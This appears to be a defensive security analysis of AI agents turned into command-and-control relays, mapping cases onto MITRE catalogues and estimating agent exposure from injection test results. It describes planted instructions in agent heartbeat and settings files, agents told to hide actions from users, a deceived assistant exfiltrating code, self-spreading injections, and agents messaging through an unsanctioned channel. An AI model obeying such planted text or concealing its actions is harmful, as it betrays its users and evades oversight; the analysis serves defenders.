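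The third tool adds instructions to a saved Claude Code conversation, and Claude follows them when the real user resumes it. An agent can therefore change from one form of relay to another, from attacker-run to hijacked, during the same intrusion. The intruder starts it at first, but later the user starts it and it acts on instructions the intruder left.

Hand also accepts the objection that none of this is new to a defender. An agent that steals cloud credentials reads the same file that a human intruder would, and a rule that watches for access to the file should catch both. But he thinks the time saved matters more, and adds that the agent's normal activity makes suspicious activity harder to pick out. The objection holds only where the monitoring treats the agent like any other program. A company may have exempted its coding agents from such rules because its developers complained about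 false alarms.

BeyondTrust, another security company, published a proof of concept in April 2026 that used a computer-use agent for command and control. Such an agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as Claude did in Rehberger's 2024 test, so an intruder could also use one to operate programs that have no command line.

Attackers had begun using their victims' AI agents by 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that Google had observed in real operations. It first takes access tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to store and share code. It then prompts AI command-line tools already installed on the machine to search for other secrets, and uploads what they find to a public GitHub page. Google describes the prompt as part of the malware and mentions no operator sending further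 tasks. QUIETVAULT is therefore good evidence that criminals will use a victim's coding agent, but weaker evidence that they use one as a command channel.

*Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a more ambitious case from the second quarter of 2026, which Google's incident responders at Mandiant investigated. An intruder, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents. Using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, the intruder planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials belonging to other parties in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed technical problems without the intruder's help. The attack traffic came from the first victim's cloud systems, and so from legitimate addresses.

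This intruder did not have to send a command for each step, because the agents received a goal and instructions at the start and worked out most of the rest. A defender who looks for regular check-ins may therefore find very few. Better evidence may be the agents' own activity, such as thousands of outgoing scans from a cloud account that had never run any before.

### An agent's settings as a way to start malware

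A more recent intrusion falls between the two forms. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe, based on Google's November 2026 threat report. A North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE changed Claude Code's settings files on its victims' machines. The next time a user started the agent, it automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

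The group used a feature that runs a chosen command when the agent starts. Claude's model did not have to read or agree to the command, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped the attack. The agent did not act as a relay, because it only started the backdoor, and a backdoor can communicate with its operator without the agent. The attack still resembles HiddenLayer's demonstration, because in both the attacker changed a file that the agent loads automatically, and the user triggered the attack by using the agent normally.

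### Malware that asks a model for commands or code

LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX send a language model requests that their authors wrote in advance, so the model doesn't relay an operator's commands. They are often discussed alongside hijacked agents because they also involve a language model and a compromised machine.

Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, found the LAMEHUG malware after people reported suspicious emails in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers emailed government authorities from compromised accounts, posing as ministry officials. CERT-UA attributed the emails, with medium confidence, to the Russian state group APT28. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

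The malware posed as an image generator. While the user typed descriptions of pictures, it requested commands from a coding model hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for openly available AI models, and ran them without checking them. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the malware probably used stolen keys for the service.

A defender could have disrupted the attack by blocking Hugging Face, which would have left the malware without commands to run, or by blocking the attackers' server, which would have stopped the stolen files from reaching them.

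The PROMPTFLUX malware prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code, every hour in one variant, so that antivirus software looking for a known version would miss it. Google found the malware in June 2025 and judged it to be still in development. Its developers had disabled the function that would have replaced its code, and it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other assets behind it.

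PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by the security company ESET, is harder to classify. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a component that sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, which the malware performs. This is close to the loop of an ordinary agent. ESET's first report covered only one use, in which PROMPTSPY kept itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps. Google found that a separate part of the program supplies the goal, and concluded that the developers probably intended to give the component other goals.

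If an operator can change that goal remotely, PROMPTSPY is an attacker-run agent, because the model would turn the operator's order into actions. The order would still have to reach the phone some other way, and the malware's conventional command-and-control connection could carry it. Operators can already use that connection to replace the Gemini key, so if Google disabled one key, they could send another. A defender would have to cut the conventional connection as well.

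## Mapping a case onto conventional command and control

Two MITRE catalogues give analysts a shared vocabulary for describing a hijacked agent to colleagues who mostly deal with conventional malware. ATT&CK covers intrusions into ordinary computers and networks, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that work through them. Most relay cases need both, because a hijacked agent still sends web requests and runs shell commands.

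### The two catalogues

ATT&CK and ATLAS both sort attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as persistence (keeping access) or command and control. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Each has an ID, such as T1102 for Web Service in ATT&CK, and ATLAS IDs begin with AML. Security teams use the IDs to search old cases and to check which attacks their monitoring covers.

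Both catalogues change often, so a mapping should state which release it uses. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces version 20 of ATT&CK, which adds techniques that involve AI. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists prompt injection among them. An analyst can no longer assume that everything about AI belongs in ATLAS. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. This affects comparisons between the two catalogues, because ATLAS kept Defense Evasion in its July release.

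That July release, 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has six entries that matter most for relays, each with a maturity label. "Demonstrated" means researchers or testers have made the technique work on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Sends commands, and often gets results, through the API of an AI service | Realized |
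| AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) | Uses a public AI assistant's web page as a relay | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Uses an agent on the victim's system for command and control | Demonstrated |
| Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) | Launches an agent in the victim's environment | Realized |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Plants text in an agent's memory or conversation to change its behaviour lastingly | Demonstrated |
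| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Changes an agent's configuration files, which can affect every agent that shares them | Demonstrated |

The number AML.T0096 (MITRE's *AI Service API*) in a case file doesn't mean that the victim was an OpenAI customer. The entry's wording can mislead someone who has only the number, because it refers to an AI service "on the victim's system". But the entry's source is Microsoft's report on SesameOp, which carried a key to an OpenAI account that wasn't the victim's.

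The AI Agent entry also notes that the attacker may tell the agent not to report its actions to the user, so a clean summary from the agent is poor evidence that nothing happened.

Maturity labels can also be out of date. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, the North Korean group that changed Claude Code's settings files, appears to have done in real attacks what AML.T0081 describes. Google's report on the group came out after the July release, which still lists the technique as Demonstrated. An analyst who uses the labels to decide what to look for first should also check recent incident reports.

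### The functions side by side

The table below compares conventional malware with the four forms of relay, function by function. "Kill switch" here means whatever ends the channel.

| Function | Conventional malware | Message-store relay | Fetch relay | Hijacked agent | Attacker-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Malicious program | Malicious program | Malicious program | The victim's own agent, with planted instructions | An agent that the intruder installs or starts |
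| Check-in | The program contacts a server on a timer | The program looks in an account at an AI service | The program asks an assistant to open a page | A heartbeat or scheduled task; with a chat connection, the operator can send messages at any time | Sometimes none, if the intruder gives it a goal at the start |
| Command format | Commands the program's authors built it to accept | The same, stored as messages | The same, repeated in the assistant's answer | Usually a request in ordinary language | Usually a request in ordinary language |
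| Transport | The operator's server or an ordinary online service | The AI service's API | The assistant's web page, then the provider's connection to the operator's site | The agent's own web requests or chat connection | The intruder's existing access to the machine, or a channel the agent opens |
| Execution | The program runs the command | The program runs the command | The program runs the command | The agent's tools, if the model complies | The agent's tools, if the model complies |
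| Persistence | A system service or scheduled task | As for conventional malware | As for conventional malware | A persistent instruction file or scheduled task | The intruder's other access, or a task that restarts the agent |
| Return of results | The same channel or a separate upload | A new message in the account | Data in the requested web address | An upload, a web request or a chat reply | The agent's output, or an upload |
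| Kill switch | Cut off the server, remove the program | Disable the key and account, remove the program | Shut the operator's site or stop the assistant opening it, remove the program | Stop the agent, remove the planted instructions and any tasks that restore them | Stop the agent, close the intruder's access |
| Main ATT&CK techniques for the channel | Application Layer Protocol (T1071) or Web Service (T1102) | Web Service: Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002) | Proxy: External Proxy (T1090.002) | T1071 or T1102, depending on the service | Those of the intruder's own channel |
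| Main ATLAS entry | Usually none | AML.T0096 | AML.T0114 | AML.T0108 | AML.T0103 |

If the command runs through a shell, an analyst can add ATT&CK's Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) in any column. T1059 describes how the command ran, regardless of what delivered it, so it doesn't distinguish one form from another.

SesameOp counts as Bidirectional Communication, a sub-technique of MITRE's Web Service technique, because its commands and results both stayed inside the OpenAI account. It is easy to confuse with another sub-technique, Dead Drop Resolver (T1102.001), because the account was a dead drop in the ordinary sense. MITRE defines a Dead Drop Resolver as a post on a legitimate site that tells malware where to find the operator's real server. The distinction matters during incident response because a resolver implies that there is another server to find.

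Proxy suits the fetch relay because the assistant sits between the infected machine and a server the operator controls. An analyst could reasonably also add Web Service, since the assistant is a legitimate online service. A hijacked agent that opens the operator's page directly has no such intermediary. It may send the page's text to a hosted model, and the model's reply may contain the tool call that carries out the task, but that connection goes to the model provider, not the operator. Labelling the provider as the operator's server would misdirect the investigation.

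An agent can send results out through a destination the company has approved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to that repository, which it could reach because GitHub was an approved domain. The test involved no lasting command channel, so it belongs only in the return row, but a hijacked agent could use the same route.

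A single intrusion may need more than one column. Zenity Labs started with a hijacked agent and finished with a Sliver implant. Hand's tools can change who runs the agent, from the intruder to a user who unknowingly runs it for the intruder. Mapping each channel separately is safer, because closing one may leave another open.

### HiddenLayer's demonstration as a worked case

HiddenLayer's script added lines to OpenClaw's heartbeat file, which sent the agent to the researchers' server for tasks. An analyst could fill in the table like this:

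| Function | What happened | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | OpenClaw acted on the added lines | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | No close match among the conventional techniques |
| Check-in | The agent contacted the server at each heartbeat | AML.T0108 | Web Protocols (T1071.001) |
| Command format | The server held a task as text for the model | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | No close match among the conventional techniques |
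| Transport | The agent made ordinary web requests to the researchers' server | AML.T0108 | Web Protocols (T1071.001) |
| Execution | The agent ran a script through its shell tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
| Persistence | The added lines entered the instructions for every new chat | AML.T0081 and AML.T0080 | No close match among the conventional techniques |
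| Return of results | The script sent the stolen keys to the same server | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) |
| Kill switch | Removing the lines would have ended the check-ins | None | None |

The last row has no numbers because both catalogues sort techniques by what attackers do. A case file still needs it because it is the row incident responders will act on.

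Web Service and Proxy, the techniques that most obviously fit SesameOp and the Copilot demonstration, don't appear in this mapping because the researchers ran their own server and OpenClaw contacted it directly. The unusual part of this case was on the machine. The network connection was of a long-established kind, and a firewall could have cut it by blocking one address.

Persistence is the hardest row to label. The heartbeat file fits context poisoning because its text became part of the model's context, and it fits changed configuration because it shaped the agent's standing instructions. Recording both is better than arguing over which is right. The case file should also name the heartbeat file, because a colleague can't tell from either technique number what to clean.

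The choice of tactic can also hide the edit. In its February 2026 review of OpenClaw, MITRE put context poisoning under Persistence but put changes to the agent's configuration (AML.T0081) under Defense Evasion, reasoning that an attacker can use them to switch off the agent's security features. HiddenLayer's script, however, changed the file to keep control. A team that searched its cases only for Persistence might miss an edit logged only as AML.T0081.

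A write-up of the case might read: "An OpenClaw agent on one laptop requested tasks from an outside server at each heartbeat and ran them through its shell tool. The instruction to do so was in its heartbeat file, which a script from a web page had changed. The agent sent stored API keys to the same server." The ATLAS numbers can follow on a separate line, since colleagues who have never opened ATLAS can act on the description without them.

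### The promptware kill chain

ATT&CK and ATLAS list techniques without requiring any particular order. A kill chain puts an attack into stages, so that defenders can ask where they might have interrupted it. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a paper from January 2026 whose authors include the security researchers Ben Nassi and Bruce Schneier, does this for attacks that begin with prompt injection. "Promptware" is their name for malicious prompts that behave like malware. The revised version of the paper has seven stages:

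1. Initial access. Malicious instructions enter the model's context, for example through a web page or an email.
2. Privilege escalation. The instructions get past the model's safety training, which the authors compare to gaining higher permissions on a computer.
3. Reconnaissance. The attacker uses the model to find out which tools, data and services it can reach.
4. Persistence. The instructions reach a memory or another store that the model will read again.
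5. Command and control. The model fetches fresh instructions from the attacker while it is running.
6. Lateral movement. The attack spreads to other users, agents or systems.
7. Actions on objective. The attacker gets what they came for, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment.

Command and control comes fifth because it usually depends on the fourth stage. An agent that does not retain the planted instruction stops checking in. The fifth stage lets the attacker change the attack's purpose after the injection has worked. It is optional, since a prompt that steals one file and never contacts the attacker for more orders can go straight to the last stage.

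HiddenLayer's demonstration fits this order fairly well. The web page provided initial access, the heartbeat file provided persistence, the visits to the server were command and control, and the stolen keys were the objective. According to MITRE's summary, the page imitated OpenClaw's own control signals to get an unapproved tool call, which arguably counts as privilege escalation. The demonstration had no lateral movement and no obvious reconnaissance before the agent began checking in.

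The chain fits the other forms poorly because they don't begin with a prompt injection. An analyst who mapped SesameOp onto the seven stages would have to invent a malicious prompt for the first one. ATT&CK describes the break-in better for these forms.

### How much of this is new

Check Point Research presents AI relays as a new version of attackers' old practice of hiding their traffic inside services that companies trust. Rehberger sees a larger change in agents, because an operator can give them a goal in plain language instead of a command and may never need to install malware. These claims can both be right because they concern different rows of the table.

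Check Point's claim holds up well for transport, where SesameOp easily fits ATT&CK's existing Web Service technique. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that researchers at Picus Labs found attackers sending command traffic through both OpenAI and Amazon's cloud to blend in and avoid blocklists. An AI company's service works for that purpose in the same way as other reputable services.

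The claim also has support from a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, in which Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years and that new technology creates an illusion of change. He was not talking about AI agents, however, and broad technique categories can make new methods look old. For example, "Command and Scripting Interpreter" covers a shell command whether a person typed it or a model generated it.

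Rehberger's point about plain language holds in the command row, but only in the two columns for agents. His Agent Commander is good evidence for it. HiddenLayer's demonstration is weaker, because the agent's task was to run a script the researchers had already written.

His claim that an attacker need not install malware is true of what remains on the machine, but less clearly true of how the attack begins. HiddenLayer's attack left only text behind, but it began by downloading and running a script. A security product that caught the script would have stopped the attack before the heartbeat file changed. Some attackers will also still want an ordinary implant, as Zenity Labs did.

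Controlling a machine through legitimate software isn't new. ATT&CK's Remote Access Tools (T1219) covers intruders who use programs such as TeamViewer, which many companies already allow for technical support. It also covers the remote features of programming tools, which can give an intruder a session through a developer's normal software. But an intruder has to install such a tool, log in to it or otherwise get control of it, whereas instructions in a document can hijack an agent that reads it.

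MITRE itself leans towards Rehberger's view. Its OpenClaw review argues that such systems open "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models don't cover, mainly through abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy. The worked case supports a narrower claim. Three of its eight rows (the implant, the command format and persistence) had no close match among the conventional techniques, but transport, execution and the return of results did.

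A security team's existing rules for suspicious web traffic, shell commands and uploads still apply to an agent unless someone has exempted it. The team also needs to record what the agent read, which instructions it kept and which tool calls the model made. A case file that contains only network addresses and file hashes leaves out the evidence that distinguishes a hijacked agent from one doing its job.

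### When there is no operator

In July 2026, AI agents under test exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel with no outside operator. Much of the table could be filled in for such a case, because there were messages, a place to leave them and agents that could act on what they read. But both catalogues define command and control as an adversary communicating with systems it has compromised. AML.T0108 is therefore the wrong label when there is no adversary, even if the traffic closely resembles command and control.

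Traffic shows that one program contacted another, and perhaps how often, but not who wrote the instruction that caused the contact. An agent that visits the same address every half hour may be working for an attacker, or its owner may have asked it to watch a page for price changes. Two agents that swap tasks may be parts of one product. They may also have found a way to pass messages that their developers didn't plan or want, which would be a serious failure of control but not an intrusion.

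Volume is no better as a test. Help Net Security's article on the Mandiant findings also describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges, and disrupted live business transactions. Someone looking only at the network might well have suspected an attack.

Matching more techniques doesn't settle the question. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of malicious AI use onto ATT&CK, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The least capable attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most capable about 20, so the count was a poor measure of skill. Some of these figures appear in TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by an employee of the data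 company Cribl. The article also points out that administrators, like intruders, routinely look up accounts and connect to remote machines.

The article recommends looking at sequence. A program that lists accounts, collects credentials, moves to another system and gathers data there within a short time deserves more suspicion than one that does the same things over several days. This is good advice for finding cases to investigate, but it is less reliable for deciding whether an agent has an operator, because an agent pursuing a badly chosen goal could take the same steps quickly with nobody directing it.

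The origin of the instruction can settle whether an attacker is directing the agent. If the agent's records show that it began contacting a server after reading an outsider's web page that contained the instruction, the case for an attacker is strong. If the instruction came from the owner, the traffic is probably legitimate. If the instruction first appears in the agent's own output, with nothing in its earlier context to prompt it, the agent may have come up with the idea itself. That last conclusion requires fairly complete records, because an attacker's page may have disappeared and the agent may have saved only a paraphrase of it.

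Until the team knows where the instruction came from, the case file should describe the behaviour without naming an operator, for example "agents exchanged messages through an unapproved service; source of the instruction not established". The team can still stop the agents immediately, because the unapproved traffic is enough reason to do so. But it shouldn't report an intruder to customers or the police based on the traffic alone, or close the case as a malfunction just because nobody has found an intruder.

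## Judging how exposed a particular agent is

A company can estimate in advance how easily an attacker could turn one of its agents into a relay. The estimate depends mostly on what the agent can do, which someone with access to its settings can check in an afternoon. How often the agent's model follows planted instructions also matters, but that is harder to measure and changes with each new model.

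A company can't judge an agent's exposure until it knows the agent is there. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw running without IT approval.

### Five questions

The answers should describe what the agent can do, even if its instructions forbid it, because written rules don't reliably prevent attacks. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested safety rules that OpenClaw users share online and add to their agents' instructions. General advice to be careful cut the success rate of the paper's attack from 65% to 55%. The strictest rules in the study told the agent never to change its own files at an outsider's request, and the attack still worked 37% of the time.

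1. **Does the agent read content that outsiders can write?** A yes makes indirect prompt injection possible. The assessor should list every source of text, including web pages, email, shared documents, group chats and add-ons, and ask who can write to each. An attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask for. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on one set of tasks also worked on tasks outside that set.
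2. **Can it contact arbitrary addresses?** A yes lets an operator send fresh commands and collect results through a server of their own. To check, the assessor can have the agent open a harmless page on a domain that the company owns but has never approved, once with its web tool and once from the shell. An approved service where anybody can open an account, such as GitHub, is a partial yes.
3. **Can it run commands?** A yes extends the damage from the agent's connected accounts to the machine itself, and lets the attacker install an ordinary implant. The settings page may be wrong about this. Zhang and colleagues cite a bug report in which an OpenClaw user permanently approved one harmless command and unknowingly approved the whole shell.
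4. **Can it write files it later obeys?** A yes lets a single successful injection outlast the session. The assessor should find every file the agent loads at the start of a session and check whether the agent can edit it. Scheduled tasks count too.
5. **Does it run unattended?** A yes gives the operator regular check-ins and removes the person who might have noticed something odd. An agent whose owner approves every request without reading it is close to unattended. One OpenClaw user complained that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and downgraded to avoid them.

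The third and fourth questions need separate answers. When Zhang and colleagues let OpenClaw run only a few harmless commands, none of their planted commands ran. The planted text still reached the agent's instruction file in 75% of trials, compared with 79% before the restriction. OpenClaw edits files with a different tool from the one that runs commands.

Some yeses matter only in combination, so counting them would be misleading. A lasting relay needs outside content to start it, a route to the operator, and something that makes the agent check for new instructions, usually a schedule or a file it obeys. An agent that reads only what its owner writes isn't exposed to indirect injection even if the other four answers are yes, though an intruder already on the machine could still start a relay.

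The five questions overlap with a better-known test. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The first question covers untrusted content, and the second roughly covers external communication.

Private data is not among the five because it affects how much harm a hijack would do more than whether an operator could keep control. The assessor should still write down what the agent can reach. An agent that can't reach private data falls outside the trifecta, but an attacker could still use it to scan other companies' systems. An email assistant with no shell and no memory could have the full trifecta, and an attacker could steal the contents of a mailbox through it in one session without ever turning it into a lasting relay.

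### Three agents compared

The answers below are for typical setups, and a single setting can change several of them.

| Question | Browsing chat assistant | Coding agent in a container | Always-on assistant on its owner's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outsiders' content? | Yes | Yes, including documentation and other people's code | Yes, including email, chats and add-ons |
| Contacts arbitrary addresses? | Usually, from the provider's servers | Depends on the container's network rules | Yes |
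| Runs commands? | Not on the user's machine | Yes, inside the container | Yes, with its owner's permissions |
| Writes files it later obeys? | Only if it has a lasting memory | Depends on which files outlive the container | Yes |
| Runs unattended? | Usually not | Often, for the length of a task | Yes |

A hostile page could make the chat assistant give a false answer or send part of the conversation out in a web address. The attacker would normally lose control when the chat ended, but a memory feature can let that control last into later chats. Connected accounts add private data that the attacker could reach. These answers don't cover fetch relays, which can affect a company that has no agents of its own.

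The coding agent is the hardest to judge from a label. A container is an isolated environment with its own files, and discarding it after each task also removes any instructions planted there. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's own container setting stopped the attack completely because changes to the instruction file never reached the real disk. But many developers give the container direct access to the project folder on their laptop, which may hold instruction files that the agent reads next time. An attacker can also reach any access keys inside the container and the code that the agent sends back to colleagues.

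The always-on assistant gets five yes answers. Trend Micro compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found them about equal in most abilities, but different in memory and supervision. ChatGPT Agent usually forgot a session when it ended, asked before sending an email and refused to make bank transfers, while OpenClaw kept a lasting memory and didn't require approval for anything. Owners can restrict OpenClaw, but few seem to. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub and found none with the container setting switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

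### From one hostile page to a hundred

An agent that reads outside content all day gives attackers many chances. Suppose each hostile page hijacks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The agent resists one page with probability 1 − *p* and resists *n* pages with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 1%, 100 hostile pages give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When *p* is 0.1%, 100 pages give about a 10% chance, and the attacker needs 1,000 to reach 63%. If a model is ten times harder to fool, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many pages for the same chance of success.

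Here *n* counts only hostile pages. If an agent reads 200 pages a day and one in 10,000 is hostile (an invented figure, since nobody has a good one), it would take nearly 14 years to encounter 100 hostile pages. An agent that reads a mailbox open to strangers is much more exposed, because one attacker could send 100 hostile emails in a morning.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If all 100 pages carry the same text, and the model either always falls for that text or never does, the later pages don't raise the chance of a success. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes this problem in security testing, where many successful attacks may be one attack repeated. But an attacker who sees which attempts fail can improve the next one. With an average success rate of 1% over 100 pages, the chance of at least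 one success could be anywhere from 1%, if every page is a copy, to 100%, if the pages all differ and exactly one is bound to work.

Published tests that report both single and repeated attempts show how far off the formula can be. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and 4.8 come from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The last row is from Zhang and colleagues. The right-hand column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

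| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a desktop without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
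| DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentWorm | 54% | 78% within 3 | 90% |

The measured figure is lower than the formula's in every row. Rounding may explain part of the gap in the first two rows, but the gap in the others is too large for that. A plausible reason is that attacks succeed early in some scenarios, while other scenarios resist almost any number of attempts. An assessor can reasonably use the formula as a pessimistic estimate for a set of existing attacks, but not as an upper limit on what a skilled person working on one particular agent could achieve.

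### What the injection tests measured

The benchmark figures for Opus 5 and 4.8 came from a test by Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios that covered coding, tool use and operating a screen. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times as often as attacks on Opus 5.

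Newer figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, gives the share of cases in which an attack on a model succeeded within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker uses version 2.0 of Gray Swan's injection benchmark, so these results may not be comparable with the July figures for Opus 5.

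With a spread this wide, an assessment has to name the model that reads the outside content. An always-on assistant may use a cheaper model for this than for chatting with its owner.

Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but it is not fully independent. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also runs private evaluations for AI companies. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes co-wrote its report on an earlier public injection contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

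An agent's measured exposure can depend as much on the kind of test as on the model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when an automated attacker adapted its attempts to the same model in a coding environment, 7.03% succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. An assessor who found only the 0.5% figure would think the agent about fourteen times safer than the 7.03% figure suggests.

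Attackers also differ in skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success. The contest mixed prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, so its average success rate is a poor estimate of *p*. But it suggests that a good attacker is a much greater threat than an average one.

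Scores of zero need particular care. Without safeguards, Opus 5 fell to 3.70% of attacks in Anthropic's browser test, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with safeguards the rate was zero across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also aren't limited to the sampled scenarios. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic to test Claude Code's Auto Mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a single success, but that Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Auto Mode, the default since August, replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check, so the result also bears on whether a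 coding agent is really supervised.

OpenAI's own recent figure is less useful because a developer's own score can't be compared with Gray Swan's rates for 15 attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports the score from OpenAI's testing in October, which implies that about 2.9% of attacks worked. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had a success against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate against that model contradicts this.

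### How far one attack could reach

The success rates above are for attacks on a single agent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a hijacked agent could pass the attack on. They set up several OpenClaw agents that could talk to one another, infected one, and counted a success only if the next agent stored the planted text, acted on it after a restart and sent it on again. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 84%.

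In a third of the trials, the planted text told the agent to fetch further instructions from an outside address, creating a command-and-control channel. About 57% of these trials succeeded. The agents also kept obeying the planted text for longer than in Rehberger's Agent Commander tests, where some agents ignored the planted instructions after a while. In all of 90 separate trials, the text was still in the instruction file after five restarts, and the agents acted on it after 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived.

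These results come from a laboratory setup that favored the attacker. All the agents ran on one computer and talked over a simulated chat channel, with no people watching and no other conversation. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers also calculated that the attack could reach most of 40,000 OpenClaw agents within a few rounds of contact, assuming that each agent meets five others per round and that the laboratory rates hold. They accept that real spread would be slower.

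An attacker may not need to send anything to the victim. When a user asks an agent to fetch a popular piece of software by name, the model may get the address wrong. If an attacker has already registered the wrong address, the agent fetches the attacker's version. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real products in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, using resources they had registered themselves. Coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf fetched the resource and carried out its instructions in 20 to 65% of runs, and always-on assistants, including OpenClaw, did so in 40 to 100%.

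The samples were small, with 20 runs for each coding tool setup and 10 for each assistant. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The researchers also chose names that models were likely to get wrong, so the figures don't apply to every download. The results still change how an assessor should answer the first question, because an agent that looks things up by name reads content that outsiders can write, even if its user only asks for well-known projects.

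In that study, OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the planted instructions in eight of ten runs. The assistants were installing skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a new task, mostly through written instructions. A good model may notice an instruction to the agent on a web page because it is out of place there, but a skill is supposed to contain instructions, and the user has asked the agent to install it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, with attacks succeeding 82% of the time through skills and 51% through web pages. A low score on an injection benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how exposed an agent is when its owner installs skills from strangers.

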